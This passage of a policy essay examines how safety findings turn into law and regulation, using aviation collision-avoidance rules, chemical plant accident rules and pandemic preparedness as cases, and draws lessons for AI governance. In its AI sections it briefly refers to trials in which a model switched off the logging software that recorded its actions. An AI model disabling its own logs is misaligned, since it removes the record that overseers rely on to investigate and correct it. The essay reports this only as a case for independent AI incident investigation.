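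The Board has argued for mandatory ADS-B In since February 2008, when the FAA was still writing its rule on ADS-B Out, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. In 2019 two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people, and in 2021 the Board asked the FAA to require the equipment on commuter and charter aircraft. The FAA replied that it preferred voluntary adoption. It later said it would not pursue any further ADS-B requirements, and repeated this in 2024. After the Washington collision, the Board included the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations in the probable cause.

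The casualty figures make the FAA's reluctance easier to understand. Homendy counted 281 deaths since 2008 in midair collisions and cases where aircraft came too close, or about 16 a year. A regulator might reasonably have hesitated to require new equipment on thousands of aircraft to prevent that many deaths, although Homendy says a small plane needs only a tablet, a headset and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars. The Washington collision had a much larger effect on the politics than on the long-run death rate.

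In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which required ADS-B In wherever the FAA already required ADS-B Out. The bill failed in the House, where leaders of two committees proposed the ALERT Act instead. The Board objected to ALERT in a public letter in February 2026, and in a separate analysis compared both bills with its recommendations. The analysis divided the airspace into five categories and found that ROTOR required working ADS-B In equipment in all five and ALERT in none. For ordinary private planes, the Board noted, ALERT required only technology "capable" of receiving the signals, and only in the busiest airspace. Several other provisions of ALERT set up a committee to study an action the Board had recommended, instead of requiring the action.

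ALERT had the advantage of breadth, since it tried to address all 50 Board recommendations from the collision. The House passed it 396 to 10 in April, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. The numbered recommendations didn't stop members from voting for a version the Board had criticised, but they allowed someone with no knowledge of avionics to see where a bill fell short.

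Negotiators reached a deal on civilian aircraft in November 2026 and on military aircraft by 7 December, when they announced the combined ROTOR bill. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that the bill would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already need ADS-B Out, and would narrow the exemption that lets military aircraft fly without broadcasting their position. IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) adds that some special and experimental aircraft would be exempt, and that the FAA would have a year from enactment to propose the detailed rule.

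As of 8 December, Congress had not passed the aviation bill. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that Congress would probably add it to a bill to fund the government, because existing funding was due to run out on 11 December. The aviation bill will expire on 3 January if Congress does not pass it in December, either on its own or as part of another bill.

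The FAA could have required the equipment without a new law. In May 2026 it told the Board that it would start a rulemaking but that legislation might determine the timetable. It had acted faster on a cheaper measure. In most controlled airspace, it had suspended the practice of letting pilots keep helicopters and planes apart by sight.

### From warning to crash to law

The table uses the earliest specific warning described above for each case.

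| | Colgan Air 3407 | Boeing 737 MAX | Washington collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 2005: NTSB on pilots' failed tests | December 2015: engineer's internal question | February 2008: NTSB on ADS-B In |
| **Crash** | 12 February 2009 | 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 29 January 2025 |
| **Deaths** | 50 | 346 | 67 |
| **Law** | 1 August 2010 | 27 December 2020 | Not passed by 8 December 2026 |
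| **Warning to crash** | About 4 years | 2 years 10 months to the first | Almost 17 years |
| **Crash to law** | Almost 18 months | 26 months from the first, 21 from the second | More than 22 months so far |

The time from warning to crash depends heavily on which warning one counts. For Colgan, it was about 19 years from the Board's 1990 list. Homendy traces the Washington warnings back to a 1969 collision in Indiana that killed 83 people, after which the Board first called for collision-avoidance systems in all civil aircraft. That was more than half a century before the Washington crash. The time from crash to law is easier to measure. Congress took almost 18 months in the Colgan case and longer in the other two, even though much of the technical work was already done.

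These are all cases in which Congress responded, so they exaggerate how often it does. The Ketchikan collision shows that a ready proposal was not enough on its own. It also led the Board to recommend ADS-B In, and the FAA refused, but Congress did not step in. The proposal was much the same in 2021 as in 2026, but the Washington collision killed more people and happened near an airport that many members of Congress use. It met nearly all of Birkland's conditions for a disaster that leads to reform, while the Ketchikan collision was too small and remote to attract much attention.

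### Existing proposals after other crises

The blogger gabsherm claims more broadly, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, that the content of crisis legislation comes almost entirely from proposals already written and people already trusted. The examples are the 2008 bank rescue, the surveillance powers that Congress approved after the September 11 attacks, and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.

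The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 began with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to recommend a national strategy for cyber defence. Four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on incident reporting. Nine months later the public learned that hackers had entered federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. In March 2022, 15 months after the hack became public, Congress passed the act, which gabsherm says drew heavily on the commission's work.

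According to gabsherm, the government implemented roughly 80 percent of the recommendations over the following five years. The SolarWinds hack can't account for all of this, because Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into the annual defence bill, which both houses passed a few days before the hack became public. Those recommendations needed only a must-pass bill and commissioners with votes in Congress. Incident reporting was harder because it placed a duty on private companies, and it became law only after SolarWinds and a 2021 ransomware attack that shut down a major fuel pipeline.

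*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, compares international responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. It argues that a crisis usually speeds up existing procedures and rarely creates new ones. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the authority and expertise to act. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks.

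WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, which could coordinate the response, and the government later gave cyber risks more weight in its emergency planning. Few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority to make them. COVID-19 did far more damage but led to few lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to weak institutions, distrust of experts and disputes over who was at fault.

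Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that reform is most likely when a crisis has a clear cause, hurts the major powers about equally, and falls in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. These conditions are plausible, but the group derived them from the same three cases it uses to illustrate them, which is the hindsight problem that critics found in Kingdon's framework.

The study also offers more support for building institutions in advance than for drafting laws in advance. Its main example of a prepared text is the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years, and it succeeded without a disaster once governments' positions aligned.

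### When the ready proposal is the wrong one

Officials who need an answer in days may adopt a proposal that already exists, even if it doesn't fit the problem. In 2008 the Treasury proposed buying bad mortgage assets from banks, using a short draft that gabsherm says officials had prepared months earlier. Within weeks of getting the money, the Treasury decided that buying shares in the banks would work faster. The law was broad enough to allow the change, but a more detailed one might have committed the government to the weaker plan.

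Aviation has the same problem on a longer timescale. The 2010 law dealt with tired and poorly trained pilots. The next US airline disaster was a collision between a jet and a military helicopter, and nothing in that law would have prevented it.

A prepared proposal can also serve the interests of whoever wrote it. Officials had wanted some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers before September 2001, and the attacks led Congress to approve them. By gabsherm's account, all three American examples came from inside government, so they are weak evidence about an outside group's chances. Countries with the least influence can fare worst. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries suffered from the financial crisis but had little say in the rules that followed.

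AI companies are much better placed than most safety groups to supply a draft. The same post counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists. After a serious AI accident, the most readily available bill may well be one that developers wrote. It might combine a weak testing requirement with preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest drafting agreements in modules, with a fixed core and parts that negotiators can adapt to the crisis. This would help with the problem of fit, but it also gives the negotiators more freedom. The NTSB's practice protects better against self-interest. It publishes its evidence with each recommendation, often years before Congress acts, so airlines, unions and manufacturers can criticize the proposal without time pressure. This protection is limited, because Congress can always add something the investigators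 never proposed, as it did with the 1,500-hour requirement.

### What AI lacks

If a body like the NTSB had received the results of the 12 trials in which a model switched off the logging software, it could have treated them as a safety study and issued a numbered recommendation that developers keep logs their models can't disable. A regulator would have had 90 days to accept or refuse the recommendation. If a real company later lost customer records in the same way, a legislative committee could ask the regulator about its answer.

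In the United States, AI has no equivalent of most of this system. No organization has a permanent mandate to investigate serious AI accidents and a legal right to the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues report that regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves, and depend on what developers report or voluntarily let them access. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluates models, but it had stopped publishing its research. gabsherm lists the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks somewhat as the NTSB investigates crashes, among the advisory bodies that have gone dormant or been dissolved.

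There is also no federal AI regulator to receive the recommendations. The FAA often refuses the Board's requests, but it has the power to grant them, and Congress knows which agency to blame when it doesn't. A similar recommendation on AI might go to the Commerce Department, which could correctly say it has no authority to impose what was recommended. State laws partly fill the gap by requiring developers to report serious incidents, but a company's report, like a pilot's account of a crash, is not an independent finding of probable cause.

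AI incidents would also be harder to investigate than air crashes. Airliners carry flight recorders, and engineers understand how metal breaks. The records of an AI incident are usually on the developer's or customer's servers, and in the 12 trials the model switched off the closest equivalent to a flight recorder. Even with complete logs, researchers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did, so an AI board might have to recommend safeguards without agreeing on a cause.

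Some parts of the system would be easy to copy. Congress could order an existing agency to publish a numbered list of safety recommendations on AI and require the responsible department to answer each one in writing. This wouldn't guarantee action, since the FAA replied to the Board about ADS-B In for years and kept refusing. But those replies also allowed Homendy to tell senators, with dates, what the FAA had known and when it had declined to act.

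## From statute to rule: chemical safety

Congress ordered a database of pilots' records in 2010, and the FAA finished the rule for it in 2021. Many statutes leave the details to an agency in this way, so a finding that Congress has accepted must still get through rulemaking. In American chemical safety, it may have to do so several times. Since 2017, every administration has tried to rewrite the main federal rule on chemical accidents, and no plant has yet had to comply with some of its most disputed requirements.

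### Bhopal and Institute

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The official death toll is about 3,800, and many estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide also made the chemical at Institute, West Virginia, where its inspectors had warned in September 1984 that a runaway reaction could destroy the storage tanks. Congressman Henry Waxman made the warning public in January 1985, and the company insisted that the plant was safe.

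On 11 August 1985 a different chemical leaked from the Institute plant. Nobody died, but about 135 people needed medical treatment. In October 1986 President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act created state and local emergency planning bodies, required companies to report sudden releases and the hazardous chemicals they stored, and set up a public inventory of routine toxic emissions.

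Congress began responding to Bhopal before the leak at Institute showed that a leak could also happen in the United States. Waxman's subcommittee held a hearing in West Virginia less than two weeks after Bhopal, and members introduced bills before the second leak. The Institute leak strengthened the case for legislation because it undermined the argument that American plants were too well run for such an accident, and because its victims had their own representatives in Congress.

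The timing also helped, because Congress was already working on a renewal of Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, whose taxes were due to expire on 30 September 1985. The Senate passed its version six weeks after the Institute leak and four days before that deadline. Congress put the right-to-know provisions into the renewal, and drafters could borrow from similar laws already in force in states such as New Jersey. Even so, a broad version of the emissions reporting survived in the House by a single vote. Because the leak and the Superfund deadline came within two months of each other, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

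### From the 1990 statute to the first rule

The 1986 act mainly gave people information. Congress turned to prevention in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which divided the work among three agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would write a standard to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would write rules to protect people outside the plant. A new Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board would investigate accidents. Congress modelled the board on the NTSB out of frustration with existing agencies' investigations, according to The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. The Chemical Safety Board had no funding for years, so it did not start work until 1998.

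EPA also missed its deadline. Congress set it for 15 November 1993, but the agency published its rule in June 1996, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). Plants then had three years to comply, so the first plans were due more than 14 years after Bhopal. The rule, called the Risk Management Program, covers plants that hold more than a set amount of a listed substance. These plants must analyse a worst-case release, review their past accidents, run a prevention programme and prepare for emergencies.

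### How rulemaking works

An agency first drafts a proposal and estimates its costs and benefits. If the proposal is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it, normally for up to 90 days, and can send it back. The agency then publishes the proposal and invites public comments, often for 30 to 60 days. It must answer the significant comments, and the revised text goes through White House review again before the agency publishes a final rule. Opponents can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choices. Repealing a rule generally requires the same steps.

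The comment period is useful to anyone with a finding because an agency has to respond to a serious comment, while it can ignore a news story. If Congress told an agency to set tests for AI models, the group with the 12 bad trials would need to submit them before the comment deadline. After the deadline, the options are more limited. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, EPA must reconsider a rule only if someone raises an objection of central importance that they could not practicably have raised in time.

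Congress can also cancel a finished rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, and senators can't filibuster it if the Senate acts within a set period. The president can veto the resolution, so it rarely succeeds against a rule the president's own agency just wrote. But if an agency sends Congress a rule within roughly the last 60 working days of a session, that period restarts in the next session. A new president and Congress can then cancel rules from the last months of the old administration. The agency may not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

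Congress had used this power successfully only once before 2017. It then cancelled 16 rules in two years.

### The Risk Management Program after West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, set off ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. That August, President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety. The EPA asked for ideas in 2014, proposed changes in March 2016 and published the final rule on 13 January 2017, a week before Obama left office.

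This exposed the rule to the Congressional Review Act, and Republicans introduced resolutions to cancel it. Congress never voted on them, but the new EPA leadership postponed the rule until February 2019. A federal appeals court threw out the postponement in August 2018, ruling that EPA had exceeded its power to delay. The ruling made little practical difference, because companies had until 2021 to comply with the main prevention duties and EPA rescinded most of them in December 2019.

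President Biden's EPA restored and extended them in March 2024, several months before the cut-off for review by the next Congress. The second Trump administration therefore had to start its own full rulemaking.

| Version | President | Main changes | What prompted it, according to EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **13 January 2017** | Obama | Added analysis of safer technology, investigation of root causes, outside audits after accidents, emergency exercises and more public information | Obama's 2013 order on chemical safety |
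| **19 December 2019** | Trump | Removed most of the new prevention duties and some public information; kept emergency coordination and exercises in modified form | Petitions to reconsider the 2017 rule |
| **11 March 2024** | Biden | Restored most of what the 2019 rule had removed; required some plants to install safeguards; added duties on employee participation, natural hazards and power loss | Biden's 2021 order on health, the environment and climate |
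| **24 February 2026 (proposal)** | Trump | Would remove the duty to install safeguards, end outside audits at once or after ten years, and cut other 2024 duties | Two orders by Trump on 20 January 2025, one of them on energy |

The safer-technology analysis is the most contested item. It requires a plant to consider holding less of a dangerous substance, replacing the substance with something safer or changing the process. The 2017 rule let a plant do the analysis and change nothing, but the 2024 rule required some plants to adopt at least one practicable safeguard.

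EPA extended the deadline for public comments on the latest proposal from 10 April to 11 May 2026. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Sidley, another law firm, expects lawsuits over the rule. Its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that industry, states and environmental groups have challenged each earlier version, and that most of those cases are still pending but dormant.

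Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 prevention duties. If EPA repeals them before then, two administrations will have adopted a duty to analyse safer technology, and both times the duty will have ended before any plant had to carry it out.

### New evidence or a new president

The government's chronology suggests that elections explain the changes. In its entry for the 2026 proposal, the Office of Management and Budget links the 2017, 2024 and 2026 versions to presidential orders. The 2019 version came from petitions, but the petitioners had a far more receptive audience after the 2016 election. Each change went in the direction the president's party favored.

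Accidents during EPA's rollback of the 2017 rule did not reverse it. In August 2017, two months after EPA had postponed the rule, flooding from Hurricane Harvey cut the power to the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, and chemicals that needed refrigeration caught fire. In November 2019, six days after EPA announced its final rollback, a plant exploded in Port Neches, Texas, and tens of thousands of people had to evacuate. EPA published the rollback in December.

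Evidence had more influence on the details. The 2024 provisions on natural hazards and power loss address the kind of failure that happened at Crosby. Most of the dead in West were responders, and the 2019 rule kept much of the 2017 rule's emergency coordination. A significant new finding also helped the rule's opponents. On 11 May 2016, two days before comments closed, federal investigators announced that someone had deliberately set the fire in West. Industry petitioners argued that they hadn't had a fair chance to address this, and EPA agreed to reconsider the rule. The finding was relevant because better maintenance doesn't prevent arson. But arson doesn't explain why so much ammonium nitrate was stored in a wooden building close to homes and schools, or why the responders were so poorly prepared for an explosion.

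The most direct lesson from West was that the Risk Management Program should cover ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded. The Chemical Safety Board recommended in January 2016 that EPA add it to the program's list, in time for the proposal that March, but none of the later versions of the rule did so under either party. Party control therefore explains the swings in the rule better than it explains this omission.

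Slow rulemaking makes the swings worse. EPA needed almost three and a half years from Obama's order to the 2017 rule, almost three years from Trump's first inauguration to the 2019 rule, and more than three years from Biden's inauguration to the 2024 rule. When a rule then gives companies three or four years to comply, the next president usually decides whether they ever have to. An AI testing rule on this timetable would be just as vulnerable to a change of president, and the models that prompted it would probably be obsolete before the first test was due.

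### The case against the rules

Industry has a substantial argument about cost. In its 2026 proposal, EPA estimates that the changes would save $235 million to $242 million a year, depending on the option and the discount rate. About 70 percent of the savings would come from no longer having to install safeguards. Outside audits account for about $2 million to $8 million a year. EPA expects small private firms to save an average of $87,400 each over ten years.

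Supporters reply that accidents are expensive too. In 2024 EPA estimated that accidents at covered plants cost more than $540 million a year. On these figures, the 2024 rule would have to prevent over 40 percent of that damage to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect. But the estimate leaves out some harms that are hard to price, and because it averages only a few recent years, it may not include a disaster on the scale the program is meant to prevent. EPA has never been able to say how many accidents the rule would prevent.

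The 2026 proposal would remove requirements because of this uncertainty, on the ground that no specific data show they reduce accidents. EPA made a similar argument in 2019, after finding no clear drop in accident rates in New Jersey and Massachusetts, which have their own rules on safer technology or toxic chemicals. That is some evidence against the federal duties, although the state rules differ from them and serious accidents are so rare that any comparison is noisy. At the federal level, the argument is partly circular, because regulators removed the 2017 duties before companies had to comply, so nobody could collect the data.

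Opponents of disclosure argue that publishing what a plant stores, and how a release would spread, could help terrorists choose a target. This concern led Congress to restrict access to plants' worst-case scenarios in 1999. Supporters of disclosure answer that nearby residents and firefighters can't prepare for a hazard they don't know about. Both points have merit, and they apply to different information. A family needs to know which chemical is nearby and what to do in a leak, but doesn't need a diagram of the plant's weakest point.

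Companies also complain that EPA's rule duplicates OSHA's standard, which many plants already follow. Williams Mullen's *EPA's Proposal to Change the Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Rule* (2026), from another law firm, calls some of the 2024 requirements "duplicative and onerous". Companies can cite the 1990 statute, which directs EPA to coordinate with OSHA. The main reply is that OSHA protects workers while EPA protects everyone else. Still, the two sets of prevention duties overlap heavily, and EPA describes its strictest tier as fundamentally identical to the OSHA standard. But OSHA has made no major change to that standard since 1992, so if EPA waits for OSHA to act first, both agencies may fail to act on newer findings.

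### The 2002 study of reactive chemicals

Some chemicals are fairly safe alone but can explode when they mix with something else or get too hot. In April 1995 an accident of this kind killed five workers at a plant in Lodi, New Jersey. Trade unions asked OSHA for stronger rules. OSHA put the subject on its agenda under President Clinton but dropped it in 2001 under President George W. Bush.

The Chemical Safety Board was already studying the problem. In an October 2002 report, it identified 167 serious incidents involving reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed 108 people in total. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that OSHA's and EPA's accident rules did not cover. The Board acknowledged that its data were incomplete and suspected the true number was higher. It recommended that OSHA extend its standard to reactive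 hazards and that EPA make a similar change to the Risk Management Program.

OSHA did not commit to a new rule and preferred guidance, training and cooperation with industry. The Board rated this response unacceptable in 2004. In December 2007, a runaway reaction caused an explosion that killed four people at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, and the Board repeated its recommendation. OSHA asked for public comments in 2013, after the explosion in West, Texas, and held a meeting on its standard in 2022, but had still not proposed a rule.

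This was a stronger safety finding than most, because it came from a federal investigator, included a count of deaths and named the regulations to change. But the 108 deaths were spread over dozens of towns and more than 21 years, or about five a year, and no single accident became nationally famous. OSHA also had a drafting problem. Its standard works from a list of dangerous chemicals, and a list can't easily capture a danger that depends on how substances are combined and at what temperature. A rule based on hazardous conditions would cover more accidents but leave companies less certain whether it applied to them.

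The change of president in 2001 probably hurt the proposal, but it doesn't explain why OSHA didn't finish when it considered the issue again during the eight years of the Obama administration. The Jacksonville explosion also shows that an accident isn't always enough to get a ready proposal adopted. The proposal was five years old by then and fitted the accident well, but the explosion attracted little attention outside Florida.

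### The lapse of the site security programme

Another chemical programme ended even though no one had decided it was a bad idea. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Inspectors reviewed security at the sites, and the department checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watch list.

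The programme's authority had an expiry date, which Congress had extended several times. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again. In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to passing the bill by unanimous consent and wanted more scrutiny of duplicate federal programmes. The Senate left for its summer recess and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Two years later Congress still hadn't restored it.

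One senator could end the programme by blocking its extension, because its authority expired on a fixed date. Lobbying and party control explain the lapse poorly, since the main chemical industry association wanted the programme to continue and a Republican House had voted almost unanimously to extend it. The lapse also weakened the security argument against publishing chemical data, or at least made it awkward, because the federal government had stopped inspecting many of the sites at risk while it was still debating whether disclosure might help attackers.

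### The Chemical Safety Board's budget

The Chemical Safety Board has outlasted several attempts to close it. It has fewer than 50 employees and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, many of which companies, trade associations and state regulators later adopted, according to The Vindicator. The White House argues that it duplicates EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replied that those agencies mostly determine whether a company broke a rule, while the Board looks for causes that may fall outside any rule, such as fatigue or poor maintenance. The reactive chemicals study supports his point, since its main finding was a gap in the two agencies' rules. The Board has also criticised the administration, calling the proposed rollback of the Risk Management Program "a significant step backwards".

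By January 2026, President Trump had asked Congress to eliminate the Board in five budget requests, and Congress had refused each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). For the 2026 fiscal year, the House proposed $8.2 million for the Board and the Senate proposed $14.4 million, and they settled on $14 million. The bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15.

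The sixth request, for 2027, was again for no funding. The House committee's first draft offered $8 million, according to a summary from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Then, on 26 May 2026, a chemical tank failed at a packaging company's mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). Eight days later the committee accepted an amendment by Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, that restored the full $14 million. Her office's announcement, *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026), presented the money as a way to get answers for the victims' families.

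This response was very fast, and most of the conditions for a fast response were present. The accident had identifiable victims, a committee was already amending the relevant bill, and the proposal only required changing a number. But Congress had settled on the same $14 million for the previous budget in January, four months before the Longview accident, so the accident may only have brought the House to that figure sooner. The accident also came 15 days after comments closed on EPA's proposal, too late for anyone to cite it in a comment filed on time.

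The committee's bill had not become law by early December. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap that kept agencies running until 11 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026), generally at 2026 funding levels (Congressional Research Service, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another extension, into February or March, was the most likely outcome. In that case the next Congress would settle the Board's budget, some nine or ten months after the deaths in Longview.

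## How attention fades and laws expire: pandemic preparedness

The House committee restored the Chemical Safety Board's budget eight days after the deaths in Longview. American pandemic preparedness has depended on similar reactions to crises for 25 years, with far larger sums at stake. An outbreak frightens people, and Congress approves emergency money and sometimes passes a law. Attention then declines, much as in Downs's issue-attention cycle. Agencies spend the money, stockpiled supplies go out of date, and health departments lose staff. Public health specialists often call this the cycle of panic and neglect. Many of the laws also expire on set dates, so Congress has to vote again to keep them, sometimes in a year when few members are thinking about disease.

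### Outbreaks and the laws that followed

Soon after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people died. Congress approved emergency money within months, and in June 2002 President Bush signed a law that supported state health departments, hospitals and a national stockpile of medicines. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, traces this law and its successors to the gaps that September 11 exposed. One successor, the Project BioShield Act of 2004, came with $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and drugs over ten years, which protected the purchases from yearly changes in political interest.

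| Event | Emergency money | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthrax letters, 2001** | About $2.9 billion | Bioterrorism preparedness law, June 2002 |
| **Avian influenza, 2005** | About $6.1 billion | Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, December 2006 |
| **H1N1 influenza, 2009** | About $7.7 billion | First renewal, March 2013 |
| **Ebola, 2014–15** | $5.4 billion | Second renewal, June 2019 |
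| **Zika, 2015–17** | $1.1 billion | Second renewal, June 2019 |

The 2006 act put the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies. It also created an agency to pay for the late stages of developing vaccines and drugs, and required a new national health security strategy every four years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024), fear of avian influenza had prompted many assessments of the country's readiness, which generally found state and local health departments unprepared. Congress acted on those findings although nobody in the United States had caught the virus. But the assessments arrived while Congress was already rewriting the relevant laws to reorganise emergency management after Hurricane Katrina.

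The emergency money didn't last. Robert Kadlec, then the HHS official responsible for preparedness, told Congress that money for pandemic medicines had come largely from special bills after outbreaks (Kadlec (2019), in *Flu Season*, published by the U.S. House of Representatives). At the same hearing, Representative Joe Kennedy cited an estimate that local health departments had cut more than 56,000 jobs since 2008, about a quarter of their workforce. The 2008 recession explains part of that loss, since it hit local budgets generally. Masks are a clearer case of neglect, because the national stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators during the H1N1 pandemic and the government never replaced most of them.

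PREDICT, a federal programme that searched for dangerous animal viruses abroad, stopped its field work in September 2019. The Bulwark, an opinion site critical of President Trump, blames his administration for ending the programme. The *Los Angeles Times* report it quotes more neutrally attributes the halt to funding that ran out. Both accounts can be true, because an administration can end a programme by not asking for more money.

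### The Crimson Contagion exercise

In August 2019, HHS ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day simulation of a pandemic. It was much like an AI evaluation, because the organisers set up an artificial situation, watched how a system behaved and wrote up the failures. But it tested the government's response, while most AI evaluations test the hazard itself.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a simulated pandemic. Tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 avian influenza and fly home with it. Doctors in Chicago detect the first American case. The stockpiled vaccine doesn't match the strain and can serve only as a first dose. The exercise began 47 days after that first case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states, 87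 hospitals and the White House National Security Council.

The main findings were about authority, money and supplies. Federal plans named HHS as the lead agency, but HHS had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. Participants couldn't agree on whether HHS or the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was in charge. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and equipment, and a special request to Congress could take two months or more. The country also couldn't make enough masks, syringes or drugs, and it wouldn't be able to import them in a pandemic. States didn't know how to request supplies, and schools closed at different times, which caused more confusion. HHS recommended a $10 billion contingency fund and clearer legal powers.

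Much of this happened within months. The United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case in January 2020, and President Trump signed the first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, 45 days later. Hospitals ran short of masks, and in March the White House moved the lead role from HHS to FEMA. The exercise was wrong on some points. HHS had thought a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely, but Trump issued one on 13 March. The summary of findings also barely mentions diagnostic testing, one of the worst failures of early 2020, perhaps because laboratories already know how to test for influenza.

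### Why the warning had little effect

Officials had the results early. A draft report from October 2019 was marked "not to be disclosed", according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a *New York Times* article republished by Pulse Uganda. Kadlec signed the cover memo of the final version on 9 December. Its handling instructions limited access to people who needed to know and required storage in a locked container. The public got the full text in September 2020, after someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

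But secrecy is only part of the explanation, because Congress knew the main result. Committee staff had taken part in a smaller exercise with Kadlec's agency. On 4 December 2019, Kadlec told a House subcommittee in writing that the country lacked the capacity to make masks, syringes and most other pandemic supplies. Representative Susan Brooks, an Indiana Republican, asked him about the shortage of surgical masks. So the finding had reached the first degree of uptake before the pandemic began.

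It went no further partly because of timing. A new power or fund would naturally have gone into the preparedness act, but Trump had signed its second renewal on 24 June 2019, seven weeks before the exercise, and the next wasn't due until 2023. Congress was still working on the annual spending bills at the time of the hearing, but Trump signed them 16 days later, and few negotiators would add $10 billion that late for a disease that didn't yet exist. If HHS had held the exercise a year earlier, Kadlec could have brought the results to a committee that was still amending the act.

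The people who had taken earlier warnings seriously had also left. In January 2017, officials from the outgoing Obama administration took about 30 members of Trump's incoming team through an imaginary influenza pandemic. By 2020 almost all the senior participants had gone. In 2018 the White House had folded its office for global health security into another one, although the National Security Council maintained that it still had staff working on pandemics full-time. The *New York Times* concluded that the planning took place too far down in the bureaucracy to get the attention of the president or Congress.

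The administration responded in part. The White House cited a September 2019 executive order on better influenza vaccines as its answer to the exercise, and HHS announced a contract in December to expand vaccine production. This work followed an existing HHS programme, but there was no comparable programme for masks or for settling who was in charge. In February 2020 the president's budget proposed cutting funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by about 9 percent, while slightly increasing it for the division that works on global pandemics.

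The warning's potential effect is easy to exaggerate. Officials run many exercises, and people remember the one that resembled a later event. HHS also pointed out that influenza differs from a coronavirus. Even if the government had accepted every finding in October, it couldn't have built a mask industry by January. But it could have placed orders, drafted a funding request and decided which agency would lead, and none of these depended on the type of virus. Party control explains little here, because a 2016 review of the Ebola response under President Obama found similar weaknesses, and officials fixed few of them either.

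### What COVID-19 changed in law

The relief laws of 2020 included some lasting measures on supplies. The CARES Act of March 2020 required the national stockpile to hold protective equipment and drug makers to plan for shortages. These provisions match Crimson Contagion's findings, but the shortages during the pandemic are enough to explain them.

Governments also used research very quickly once they needed it. Yian Yin and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2021 that many policy documents from the first months of the pandemic drew on recent, peer-reviewed and widely cited papers. The committee papers that Furnas and colleagues studied, by contrast, cited research that was often years old. International bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) did most of the direct citing in the pandemic documents, while national governments mainly used science through those bodies' documents.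 The speed suggests that slow publication is not the main obstacle when officials are looking for answers, which most were not yet doing when Crimson Contagion produced its findings.

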